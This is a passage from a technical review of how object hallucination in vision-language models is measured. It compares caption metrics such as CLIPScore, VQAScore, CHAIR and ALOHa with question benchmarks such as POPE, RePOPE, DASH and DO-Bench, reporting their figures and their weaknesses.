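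*Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues, 2024) revised the method as PAC-S++, which makes small adjustments throughout both encoders.

### VQAScore: asking a model whether the text fits

A generative VLM can read the caption word by word alongside the image. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, use this in VQAScore, which they designed mainly to check whether generated images match their prompts. They insert the text into a fixed question and take the probability that the model's answer is "Yes":

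VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.")

VQAScore never reduces the caption to a single vector, so the token for "snowboard" can draw directly on the visual tokens for the part of the image that contains the skis. The probability of "Yes" is also more informative than the answer. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 for the true caption and 0.70 for the foil, it would answer "yes" to both, but VQAScore would still rank the true caption higher.

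VQAScore's advantage over CLIPScore is clearest on Winoground, a benchmark in which each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. To pass an item, a score must match both captions and both images correctly. CLIPScore passed 7.8% of the items, below the 16.7% expected from guessing, and people passed 85.5%. VQAScore passed 29.8% with LLaVA-1.5 and 46.0% with CLIP-FlanT5, a model that Lin, Pathak and colleagues built for the purpose.

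They attribute part of this improvement to the order of processing. In LLaVA-1.5 the image tokens come before the question, so the question can't influence them, whereas in CLIP-FlanT5 image and question tokens influence each other. But the two also use different language models, and FlanT5 had already been trained on more than 400 language datasets, which may account for some of the difference.

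*DEPICT* (2026) combines VQAScore's question with a set of narrower yes/no questions. A model answers each narrower question twice, once from the image and once from the text alone, based on what a faithful image should contain. The score reflects how well the answers agree.

### VLMs as judges

Other metrics ask a model for a rating. The 2025 survey describes CLAIR, in which GPT-3.5 rates how well a caption agrees with reference captions, without access to the image. *FLEUR* (2024) uses a VLM, LLaVA-1.5-13B, to rate the caption against the image without references and explain the rating. It then applies a smoothing function to bring the rating closer to human judgements. *DISCODE* (2025) also works without references and asks for a score between 0.0 and 1.0.

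An explanation can help a person check the rating, for example if it mentions a snowboard that isn't in the image. But it doesn't prove that the model used the image to reach its rating, since a model can write a plausible justification for almost any rating.

### Ranking the true caption above its foil

Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on one pair of captions for each of 32,000 FOIL-COCO images. Sarto and colleagues used 8,000 pairs for both versions of PAC-S and left out the images they had trained on. The table shows how often each score ranked the true caption higher. Guessing would give 50%. For CLIPScore and PAC-S, the columns with references give results for variants that take the harmonic mean of the usual score and the caption's similarity to the closest reference.

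| Score | No references | One reference | Four references |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | – | 85.7% | 94.1% |
| CLIPScore | 87.2% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| PAC-S | 89.9% | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| PAC-S++ | 90.2% | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| FLEUR | 96.8% | – | – |
| G-VEval | – | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| DISCODE | 98.2% | – | – |

CLIPScore's 87.2% means that small score differences like the one in the skiing example usually favor the correct caption. PAC-S does 2.7 points better, but the comparison is shaky because Sarto and colleagues list exactly the same three figures for CLIPScore that Hessel and colleagues obtained on 32,000 pairs. This suggests that Sarto and colleagues copied the figures instead of rerunning CLIPScore on their own 8,000 pairs. The choice of pairs and references can make a difference of this size. CIDEr with one reference, for example, scored 82.5% in Hessel and colleagues' test and 85.7% in Sarto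 and colleagues'.

Using a larger CLIP model also helps at least as much as the additional training. According to the first PAC-S paper, CLIPScore rises to 90.9% and PAC-S to 91.9% with the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP.

The judges do best. *DISCODE* overstates its lead by claiming to outperform every baseline, since G-VEval, another judge, scores slightly higher when it has four references. FLEUR's result also shows that agreeing with people about quality is different from catching a wrong object. Its correlation with the expert ratings mentioned above was 53.0, slightly below PAC-S's 54.3, but it scored nearly 7 points higher on foils.

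Some of this accuracy may come from the caption text alone. GPT-2 did well on FOIL-COCO pairs by choosing the more probable sentence, without using the images, and a judge built on a language model could use the same cue. Rerunning the judges with the images removed would show how much they rely on that cue.

### What the references give away

CIDEr can reach 94.1% accuracy without using the image because Shekhar and colleagues replaced only words that appeared in more than one of an image's five captions. If "skis" in one caption became "snowboard", at least one of the other four still contained "skis", so CIDEr always has the right word to compare against when it uses all four as references. Accuracy falls to 85.7% with only one reference, which may not mention the skis.

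The references thus work as an answer key. Without them, the skis have to be recognised from the pixels, which explains why CLIPScore and PAC-S lose several points. The survey concludes from such drops that scores need references to detect hallucinated objects, but its figures suggest that this is mainly true of scores based on CLIP. FLEUR without references reached 96.8%, higher than every reference-based score in the survey except FLEUR's own reference-based version, which reached 97.3%. Someone also has to write the references, so a new photograph that a user uploads has none.

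### Errors that a model actually made

An earlier study, *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (Ahmadi and Agrawal, 2023), found that reference-free scores did much worse outside FOIL-COCO. Ahmadi and Agrawal took questions about images and the wrong answers that a model called ALBEF had given. A language model turned each question and wrong answer into a sentence, such as "The color of the grass is green", and did the same with the correct answer.

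On 38,383 such pairs, CLIPScore failed to rank the true sentence higher 46.3% of the time and PAC-S 46.8%, so both were only slightly better than guessing. UMIC, which was trained partly on deliberately flawed captions, failed 46.0% of the time. People failed on 15.4% of a sample of 2,000 pairs. Some of the failures reflect bad labels. The researchers checked 100 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 10 were right.

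Many of these errors concern colours, numbers or times, which seem to be harder to score correctly than objects. In a related comparison, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1, CLIPScore averaged 0.544 for correct answers to "what animal" questions and 0.436 for incorrect ones. For "how many" questions, incorrect answers averaged slightly higher than correct ones, at 0.475 and 0.468. The 46% failure rate is therefore probably too high for foils that replace one object with another.

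CLIPScore can also reward a caption for naming an object in the image, even when that word makes the caption wrong. For one image, "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736, while the true sentence, "The color of the grass is brown", scored 0.405. Across 23,841 sets of captions, those with the name of a visible object inserted in this way scored higher on average than those with the correct answer. Scores also rose with the number of objects mentioned. True captions that named one, two and three objects averaged 0.449, 0.512 and 0.561.

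### Long captions

That last result matters for current VLMs, which often write several sentences. In the survey, LLaVA-1.5's average CLIPScore rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.813, when its captions grew from about 15 words to 50, while CIDEr fell almost to zero. The survey takes this stability as a sign that scores like CLIPScore remain reliable for long captions. But a high average doesn't show that the score drops when a 50-word caption names one wrong object. If naming more of the visible objects raises CLIPScore, a caption could gain more from a correctly named backpack and slope than it loses from an invented snowboard.

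*DiscoSG* (2025) handles longer text by converting a description of several sentences into a scene graph, a structured list of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. It also introduces D-FOIL, which pairs long VLM captions that contain hallucinations with corrected versions. This matches how people use VLMs better than replacing one noun in a ten-word caption does. Like the tests on FOIL-COCO, though, it only measures whether the corrected caption in each pair gets the higher score.

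### Judging a caption that arrives alone

In practice, a user usually has only one caption and no corrected version to compare it with. To flag errors, the user needs a threshold score below which a caption counts as wrong, and the same threshold has to work for different images.

Suppose a second photograph shows a distant skier. Its true caption has a CLIPScore of 0.700 and its foil 0.680. CLIPScore ranks both this pair and the earlier one correctly, so its accuracy on pairs is 100%. But no single threshold can separate the true captions from the foils, because it would have to be above 0.760 to reject the first foil and no higher than 0.700 to accept the second true caption.

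Real scores vary for reasons unrelated to errors. Ahmadi and Agrawal show a photograph for which "There is a pizza" scored 0.632 and "There is a knife" scored 0.460, though both are true. They also compared 135,908 correct and 43,389 incorrect sentences across many images. The average CLIPScore was 0.480 for the correct sentences and 0.481 for the incorrect ones, and the distributions overlapped heavily. The mixture of question types explains some of this similarity, but a user who applied one threshold to all the sentences would face the same mixture.

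VQAScore does better when used to compare captions across images. Lin, Pathak and colleagues report AUROC for ranking matching image-text pairs above mismatched ones on three human-labelled sets of generated or edited images.

| Score | DrawBench | EditBench | COCO-T2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 49.1% | 60.6% | 63.7% |
| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | 85.3% | 77.0% | 85.0% |

CLIPScore was no better than guessing on DrawBench. VQAScore was much better on all three sets, but it still put 15% to 23% of such comparisons in the wrong order, so any threshold would miss some mismatches or reject some good matches. These mismatches are also more varied than a single wrong noun, so the figures are only a rough guide to how VQAScore would handle foils.

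VLM judges' high accuracy on pairs may not carry over to single captions either, since all four VLMs that Parcalabescu and Frank tested did worse on single captions than on pairs. The judges' results also can't be compared with the roughly 92% that people achieved on FOIL-COCO, because the people saw one caption at a time.

*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* tests single captions with a method based on CLIPScore. The method hides different words of the caption and parts of the image, and measures how much the score rises when a given word is missing. If hiding "snowboard" raises the score by more than a threshold, the method flags both that word and the caption. The researchers set the threshold on separate FOIL-COCO data so that about 20% of the flags would be false.

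On 198,960 image-caption pairs, the CLIPScore method's average precision at identifying foils (captions with a wrong word) was 59.7% with a small CLIP model and 63.4% with a large one. Average precision summarises how many of the flagged captions are wrong. Guessing would give about 50%, because half the captions are foils. A method that traces each word's influence through CLIP's gradients reached 80.6%, so CLIP holds more information about the wrong word than this use of CLIPScore extracts.

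Longer captions also tend to need a higher threshold. A threshold set on long captions therefore tends to flag too few words in short ones, and one set on COCO's ten-word captions could cause many false alarms in a VLM's longer descriptions.

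## Absent objects in captions that models write themselves

Researchers can check the objects in a caption one by one instead of rating the caption as a whole. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard method, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance).

### How CHAIR counts wrong objects

CHAIR works on COCO photographs and covers only the 80 object categories that COCO labels. It has four steps.

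1. Split the caption into words and make plurals singular.
2. Use a list of synonyms to convert words into COCO categories, so that "player" becomes person. A rule for two-word names prevents "hot dog" from counting as a dog.
3. List the objects in the image. This list combines COCO's labels with every object named in the human reference captions, which go through the same first two steps.
4. Count an object in the caption as hallucinated if it isn't on the list.

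The labels and the reference captions each cover objects that the other misses. COCO has a label for dining tables but not for coffee tables, which people also call "tables", and the reference captions omit many labelled objects. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one of the two sources inflated the error rates.

CHAIR gives two figures:

CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

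CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Suppose a model writes two captions for the skiing photograph, and the synonym list maps "skier" to person.

| Caption | Objects extracted | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| "A skier with a backpack on a snowy slope." | person, backpack | none |
| "A person with a backpack on a snowboard." | person, backpack, snowboard | snowboard |

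One of the five mentions is wrong, so CHAIRi is 20%. One of the two captions contains an error, so CHAIRs is 50%. The word "slope" has no effect because it isn't a COCO category. Neither caption mentions the skis, but CHAIR has no penalty for missed objects.

Repetition also lowers CHAIRi. If the second caption continued with "The person is smiling and the backpack is red", one mention in seven would be wrong and CHAIRi would fall to 14%, although the caption would still mention the snowboard. This matters for current models because they repeat objects often. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026), 57% to 65% of the object mentions in captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and four retrained versions of it repeated a category that the caption had already named.

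### Errors that a language model would predict

Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioning models that wrote single sentences of about nine words. Depending on the model, 7.4% to 17.7% of the captions contained a hallucinated object. For nearly all the models, the most common hallucinated object was a dining table, which often appeared in the caption after the word "sitting".

Training a model directly for a higher CIDEr score often made the problem worse. This training raised the TopDown model's CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised its CHAIRs from 8.4% to 13.6%.

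The researchers looked for the cause by comparing the wrong words with the predictions of two simpler models. An image model predicted objects from the image alone, and a language model predicted each word from the preceding words alone. In one example, a captioning model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image with no fork. The language model's top predictions for the last word were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl". The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, so the captioning model probably wrote "fork" because of the preceding words.

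They then made this comparison for five versions of TopDown with progressively fewer components. Versions that hallucinated more tended to make errors that the language model would predict, while those that hallucinated less tended to make errors that the image model would predict. This fits the idea that a model relies more on its language prior when it makes poor use of the image. But this is only a correlation across five closely related models, and the language model and image model would both predict some of the same wrong words.

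### Where CHAIR miscounts

CHAIR ignores invented objects outside its 80 categories, so a model could add goggles and a teapot to its caption of the skiing photograph without affecting either figure. It also counts a correct word as a hallucination if the object is in the image but nobody labelled it or mentioned it in a reference caption.

Matching words without their context causes further mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B often used "orange" as a colour, which CHAIR counted as the fruit, so they left the word out of their analysis. They also note that CHAIR would count a hallucinated person in a caption that calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon. But if a photograph shows one person and the caption describes two, CHAIR counts no error.

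Long, conversational captions give models more chances to mention absent objects than the nine-word captions of 2018 did. Researchers who use CHAIR on edited images have to first update the labels to match the edits.

### ALOHa: objects outside the list

*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed list with a three-stage method that uses a language model and a measure of similarity in meaning.

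1. ChatGPT extracts the visible objects from the caption and from the reference captions, including descriptions such as "purple shirt". An object detector adds what it finds in the image to the reference objects.
2. The method adjusts both lists for vagueness and doubt. If a reference mentions a "white shirt", a caption may say "shirt" without penalty, but not "purple shirt". Objects that the caption describes as merely possible don't count against it.
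3. A text encoder converts each object's name into a vector. An algorithm called the Hungarian method then pairs caption objects with different reference objects so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

Each object in the caption is scored by its similarity to its partner, and the caption's score is the lowest of these. Suppose the references for the skiing photograph mention a skier, a backpack and skis. To use invented numbers, "person" might match "skier" at 0.7, "backpack" would match "backpack" at 1.0, and "snowboard" might match "skis" at 0.6. The caption would then score 0.6, and "snowboard" would be the most suspect word.

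The table shows how often each method correctly identified a hallucinated object in captions known to contain an error. HAT is a set of COCO captions in which experts marked the errors. Nocaps-FOIL contains foils with objects beyond COCO's categories.

| Test | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| HAT | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| Nocaps-FOIL | 14.4% | 45.2% |
| FOIL-COCO | 79.0% | 40.0% |

ALOHa's gains of 13.6 and 30.8 percentage points are large, but it still found the wrong object in only a fifth of the HAT captions. Part of the reason is that HAT also includes wrong verbs and relations, which a comparison of objects can't detect. FOIL-COCO is the best case for CHAIR because all the replaced words come from COCO's own categories, and it is hard for ALOHa because the replacements are close in meaning to the originals. In an example from another dataset, ALOHa gave a high score to a hallucinated "electric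 guitar" because the references mentioned an acoustic one.

Like CHAIR, ALOHa needs reference captions. Its results can also change when the company behind its language model updates the model. Most of the studies below still use CHAIR.

### Error rates of recent models

Two 2026 studies report error rates for captions of COCO images. In *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked four models to describe 500 images in detail. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 images and counted only the first mention of each object.

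| Model | Captions with a wrong object | Wrong share of all mentions | Wrong share of first mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 60.8% | 18.9% | – |
| InstructBLIP-7B | – | – | 26.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0% | 15.4% | 25.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 45.8% | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6% | 9.9% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | – | 20.8% |
| InternVL2-8B | – | – | 18.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | – | – | 15.1% |

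The last two columns aren't comparable. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate is much higher for first mentions, mainly because captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. Lee found a similar gap within a single set of the model's captions, where 14.4% of all mentions and 26.4% of distinct objects were wrong.

The newer models made fewer errors, but even in Gemma 4 E4B's captions, about one in seven of the objects named were not in the image. All of these models are small and open, and Chen and colleagues warn that larger frontier models may have different error rates.

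The prompt also affects the error rate. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports that the share of InstructBLIP's captions with an error fell from 59.1% to 45.1% when the prompt included instructions meant to discourage hallucination.

Models' captions are now about ten times as long as they were in 2018, so the first column doesn't show that models have become worse. If each mention independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, 10% of captions with two mentions would contain an error, compared with 40% of captions with ten mentions.

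### Why errors gather late in long captions

Longer captions contain more errors, both because they mention more objects and because objects mentioned later are more likely to be wrong. Liu, Wen and colleagues divided each of 100 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B into its first fifth and the rest. The share of wrong objects was about ten times higher in the rest.

The same link between length and errors appears in answers about chest X-rays. In *HalluCXR* (2026), length alone distinguished answers with hallucinations from those without at an AUROC of 78.2% across all models, and 89.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Length did not distinguish them on narrow questions, where all the answers were short.

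Researchers have proposed several causes:

- **Length itself.** Uncertainty builds up with each word the model generates.
- **Earlier words.** The model increasingly predicts objects from the text it has already written.
- **Fading attention.** The model gives less weight to the image as the text grows.
- **Difficult objects last.** Chen and colleagues suggest that models name large, obvious objects first and leave small ones, which are harder to recognise, until the end.

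An experiment presented at the 2025 ICCV conference helps to separate these causes. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues cropped images to a central square with about a third of the original area, and updated the labels. Hallucinations then appeared earlier relative to the length of the caption. The same happened when the researchers kept the whole image but included two sentences describing it in the prompt and asked for other details. Hallucinations appeared earlier still as they added more description.

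Cropping adds no text, so length and attention that fades as text accumulates can't easily explain why the errors moved. Zheng and colleagues think that a model first names what it recognises, then keeps writing to make the description seem complete, filling in objects that suit the scene. The errors also weren't random. When the researchers gave each image five different prompts, about 70% of the hallucinated objects appeared in more than one answer.

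However, both changes also leave the model with fewer easy objects to describe, so the results fit equally well with the idea that difficult objects come last. Chen and colleagues tested this idea by asking LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest or least obvious things first. Hallucinations then appeared much earlier in the captions. If length or fading attention were the main cause, most errors should still have come late. However, the prompt itself may have created some of the early errors, because it asks for objects the model can barely detect.

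#### Evidence that earlier words matter

Rohrbach and colleagues had already found direct evidence that one wrong word can affect the words after it. They prevented TopDown from naming absent COCO objects and compared the results with its normal captions. The words after the hallucinated object in the normal caption differed 47.3% of the time. In some cases one hallucinated object led to another, such as a cat that led to a chair.

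Liu, Wen and colleagues measured the influence of earlier words in LLaVA-1.5-7B. At each step of a caption, they calculated the probabilities of the next word with and without the image, keeping the earlier words the same. They compared the two sets using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the sets are identical. The divergence was high for objects named early and dropped sharply after about the first fifth of the caption, where errors also became common. A small divergence doesn't prove that the model isn't using the image, because the earlier words may already carry information from it.

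Their second test removed the earlier words by asking the model to describe any element of the image in one word or phrase. They recorded the probability it gave to each object from the caption. This probability separated real objects from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of 85%, compared with 69% for the object's probability within the caption. The model therefore had information about which objects were present that its captions did not fully reflect. But the one-word prompt also favours prominent objects, which are rarely hallucinated, and this may explain some of the improvement.

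#### Evidence on fading attention

*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports that attention to the image falls during long answers and that lower attention goes with more hallucinations. In *Keep Images in Sight* (2026), the researchers placed up to 32,000 tokens of text between an image and a question about it. The share of LLaVA's attention on the image fell from 11.08% to 1.51%, and several models became much less accurate.

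Some of this decline is arithmetic. Attention weights add up to 100%, so every new token competes with the image for a share.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the image's share of attention predicted individual errors poorly. Its AUROC was 44.9% for LLaVA-1.5, 57.3% for Qwen-VL and 64.3% for MiniGPT-4. The word's position predicted errors better in all three models, with an AUROC of about 71%. Attention may still matter in other tasks. *Don't Blink* (2026) found that in models that reason at length about an image, attention to the image helped predict whether the answer was right, even after accounting for length.

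Length alone is the weakest of the four explanations. RLAIF-V, a retrained version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, writes slightly longer captions than the original (93 words compared with 90), yet Lee found that only 3.4% of its object mentions were wrong, compared with 14.4% for the original. Much of that improvement, though, comes from RLAIF-V naming fewer objects.

### Fewer errors by saying less

The caption "A person." would get a perfect CHAIR score for the skiing photograph. To detect models that score well by naming few objects, researchers usually report recall alongside CHAIR. Recall is the share of the objects in the images that the captions name. AMBER, a benchmark with its own labelled images, has a similar measure called Cover.

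Lee compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four versions retrained by preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. These are the results on 500 COCO images:

| Model | Wrong share of mentions | Recall | Different objects per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
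| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

All four retrained versions made fewer errors but also named fewer of the objects in the images. None had a significantly better F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

Lee tested how much of the improvement came from naming fewer objects by making the original model end its captions earlier. This required no training, only raising the score of the token that marks the end. When the original model's recall had fallen to 68.4%, the same as RLAIF-V's, its error rate was about 7.7%. Stopping early therefore accounted for 6.7 of the 11 points by which RLAIF-V improved on the original, or 61%. It accounted for 77% of the improvement for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. HA-DPO had no measurable advantage over the original model at equal recall.

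Stopping early works so well because the errors are concentrated late in the caption. But the retrained versions still write long captions, so they aren't simply stopping early. When Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write more, the models recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall, and 94% to 96% of the added object mentions were repeats. Comparing captions of equal length would therefore miss most of the effect.

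The same trade-off appears in methods that change how a model generates text without retraining it. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six such methods on three models. Higher recall went with a higher share of captions containing an error (correlation 0.73), and the correlation on AMBER was similar (0.70). Two methods reduced errors on CHAIR without losing recall, but none both reduced errors and raised coverage.

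Limiting caption length only partly controls for the effect of shorter captions on hallucination rates. A method in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reduced hallucinations but also cut the average caption from 61.1 words to 29.6 and recall from 78% to 70%. When the original and modified models were both limited to 64 tokens, the method still lowered the share of captions with an error from 28.0% to 21.5%. Its captions were shorter than the original model's even under this limit, so brevity may explain some of the remaining difference.

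A model that names more objects can also have more responses containing hallucinations, even when a smaller share of its mentions are wrong. On AMBER, Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL named 71.8% of the labelled objects, while LLaVA-1.5 named 50.2%. Of the objects each model mentioned, 6.6% were wrong for Qwen2-VL and 11.2% for LLaVA-1.5. But slightly more of Qwen2-VL's responses contained at least one hallucination (50.3% compared with 47.9%), because it named so many more objects.

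## Questions and prompts that name an absent object

Captions reveal only the absent objects that a model includes unprompted. With a question, the experimenter chooses the object, so every model gets the same test and nobody has to decide which words in a long description count as objects. The wording can also push the model towards an answer. "Is there a snowboard?" leaves both answers open, "What colour is the snowboard?" assumes that there is one, and "I am certain there is a snowboard" states it outright.

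### POPE: yes/no questions about one object

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, which became the standard test of this kind. It has six questions for each of 500 COCO photographs, all in the form "Is there a snowboard in the image?" Three name objects that COCO's labels list for the image, and three name objects that the labels don't list, so "yes" is right half the time.

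POPE has three versions, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

- **Random** picks any absent object. For the skiing photograph, this might be a toaster.
- **Popular** picks the absent objects that are most common in COCO as a whole, such as a chair.
- **Adversarial** picks the absent objects that most often appear alongside those in the image, such as a snowboard.

Li, Du and colleagues designed the popular and adversarial versions after studying captions by four models. In those captions, 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects came from the ten most common of COCO's 80 categories. The table shows how often three models said "yes" on POPE, calculated from the published scores.

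| Model | Absent, random | Absent, popular | Absent, adversarial | Present objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 16% | 31% | 45% | 94% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27% | 46% | 50% | 83% |
| LLaVA (first version) | 91% | 95% | 98% | 100% |

InstructBLIP's false "yes" answers nearly tripled from the random version to the adversarial one, as expected from co-occurrence bias. LLaVA answered "yes" to almost every question, so its results are little evidence of which objects it recognised.

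POPE's main score, F1, partly hides this bias. A program that always answers "yes" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. LLaVA scored 67.0% on the adversarial version. An F1 in the high 60s can therefore mean that the model isn't telling present and absent objects apart at all.

The bias also weakens one argument for POPE. Li, Du and colleagues concluded that POPE is more stable than CHAIRi because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings of the question, while its CHAIRi ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four wordings of a request for a caption. But a model that answers "yes" to nearly every question will score close to 66.7% whatever the wording. InstructBLIP would have been a better model for this check.

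A false "yes" also doesn't mean that the model would have mentioned the object unprompted. InstructBLIP hallucinated an object in fewer than 4% of its very short captions, yet it said "yes" to 45% of the adversarial objects. A "no" was a more reliable guide to its captions, since none of the 1,303 objects it denied appeared in them.

### Errors in POPE's labels

POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, so it treats an object as absent if COCO has no label for it. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-label all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a kite on someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The "no" labels were more accurate, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. Most of these errors involved objects that are hard to spot, such as people behind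 glass. Ambiguous cases included teddy bears, which may or may not count as bears.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. The table shows five of the models, with scores averaged over the three versions.

| Model | Share of "yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
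| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4th) | 91.1% (12th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

The models that rose after the correction said "yes" less often. POPE wrongly labels a motorcycle as present next to a scooter, so a model gains a point there only by wrongly answering "yes". Far more of the "yes" labels than the "no" labels were wrong, so POPE had been rewarding models for agreeing. On the random version, correcting the labels raised InternVL2.5-26B's count of false "yes" answers from 60 to 111, so wrong labels had been hiding almost half of them.

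Label errors explain only part of why the adversarial version is harder. In that version, 2.2% of the "no" labels were wrong and 7.3% were ambiguous, compared with 0.3% and 1.3% in the random version. Even if InstructBLIP had said "yes" to all of these objects, they would account for only about 8 of the 28 points between its error rates on the two versions.

For models that already do well, though, the label errors matter a lot. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a method that accepts some of a model's answers after a single view of the image and sends others for further checks. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of the accepted answers were wrong. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were ambiguous, and only 56 were wrong. A method that gains a point or two on the original POPE may therefore only be matching more of COCO's labeling mistakes.

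### DASH: searching for images that trigger a false "yes"

High scores on POPE may also reflect its narrow range, since it covers only ordinary photographs and 80 types of object. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched billions of web images for ones that make a model report an absent object. It repeated the following steps for each of 380 types of object.

1. Create 50 search queries. In one variant, a language model describes scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. In the other, an image generator produces pictures designed to mislead the VLM.
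2. Retrieve 20 real images for each query. Discard any in which an object detector finds even weak signs of the object, then keep those for which the VLM answers "yes" to "Can you see a dam in this image?", or whatever the object is.
3. Look up 50 similar images for each one kept, and repeat the checks.
4. Group the successful images into clusters.

The image generator adjusts its pictures to minimise this quantity:

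loss = −log P(VLM answers "Yes") − log(1 − P(detector finds the object))

The first term falls as the VLM becomes more confident that the object is there. The second stops the generator from drawing the object.

Augustin and colleagues ran the search on three VLMs and found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. Some of the associations make sense, such as when PaliGemma, a small model from Google, falsely detected water cannons in pictures of fireboats. Others are much odder. PaliGemma also detected leopards in pictures of beads, possibly because "leopard beads" exist, and a version of LLaVA-NeXT detected dams in pictures of cartoon frogs and orange leaves. A test built from objects that co-occur in COCO would not include a question about a dam in a picture of a frog.

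The automatic checks worked fairly well. In a sample of the images found for PaliGemma, people saw the object in 5.2% and considered 7.8% ambiguous. Both rates were higher among the 137 supposedly false "yes" answers PaliGemma had given on part of POPE, where the object was visible in 25.5% of cases and ambiguous in another 22.6%.

Augustin and colleagues built a harder benchmark, DASH-B, from images in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL had wrongly reported an object. Two people confirmed that the object was absent. The benchmark has 1,341 of these images and the same number with the object present. Ovis2-8B correctly denied 94.9% of absent objects on POPE but only 44.8% on DASH-B. PaliGemma2-3B fell from 97.3% to 40.9%, and GPT-4o mini, the best model tested, scored 76.7% on DASH-B. The results show that POPE misses many errors, even in models with near-perfect scores on it. They don't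 estimate how often the models err in everyday use, because every absent-object image was chosen for having already produced errors from two other models.

The search also gives some evidence that false "yes" answers depend on both the language model and the vision encoder. Three versions of LLaVA-NeXT that differ only in their language model answered "yes" for 49%, 31% and 26% of one set of images found for PaliGemma. When only the vision encoder was changed, a model gave a false "yes" 60% of the time on average with CLIP's encoder and 43% with SigLIP's. In both comparisons, however, the models with fewer false "yes" answers also recognised fewer objects that were present, so part of the difference is a general tendency to answer "yes".

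Wording affected the answers more here than Li, Du and colleagues' check on LLaVA suggested. PaliGemma answered "yes" for 71.6% of the images on average across 11 wordings, but for only 31% when the question resembled one from its training.

### DO-Bench: separating poor perception from pressure

If a model says there is no typewriter in a kitchen that has one, it may have failed to make out the typewriter among the clutter, or something in the text may have led it to say "no". An accuracy score counts both as the same error. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two causes in *DO-Bench* by varying the image and the text independently.

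They generated 124 scenes, each with one out-of-place object that is present and one expected object that they edited out. To vary the text, they put a statement before the question, such as "I suspect there is no typewriter in the image", and then replaced "suspect" with "believe" and "am certain". To vary the image, they kept the question neutral and cropped the picture, first to the out-of-place object and its surroundings and then to the object alone. This gives ten questions per scene and two scores:

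PerceptionAbility = 100 − average % of present objects missed in the two cropped views

PriorRobust = 100 − average % error as the statements grow more certain

PriorRobust averages the error rates for present and absent objects across prompts ranging from a neutral question to "I am certain". Wang and colleagues' main text gives examples only of statements denying that an object is present, but the scores of older models imply that the statements about removed objects described them as present. A model that always answered "yes", or always "no", would score 50. A model that answered every neutral question correctly but then agreed with every statement would score about 17, and several older models did worse.

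| Model | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7% | 67.9 | 21.8 |
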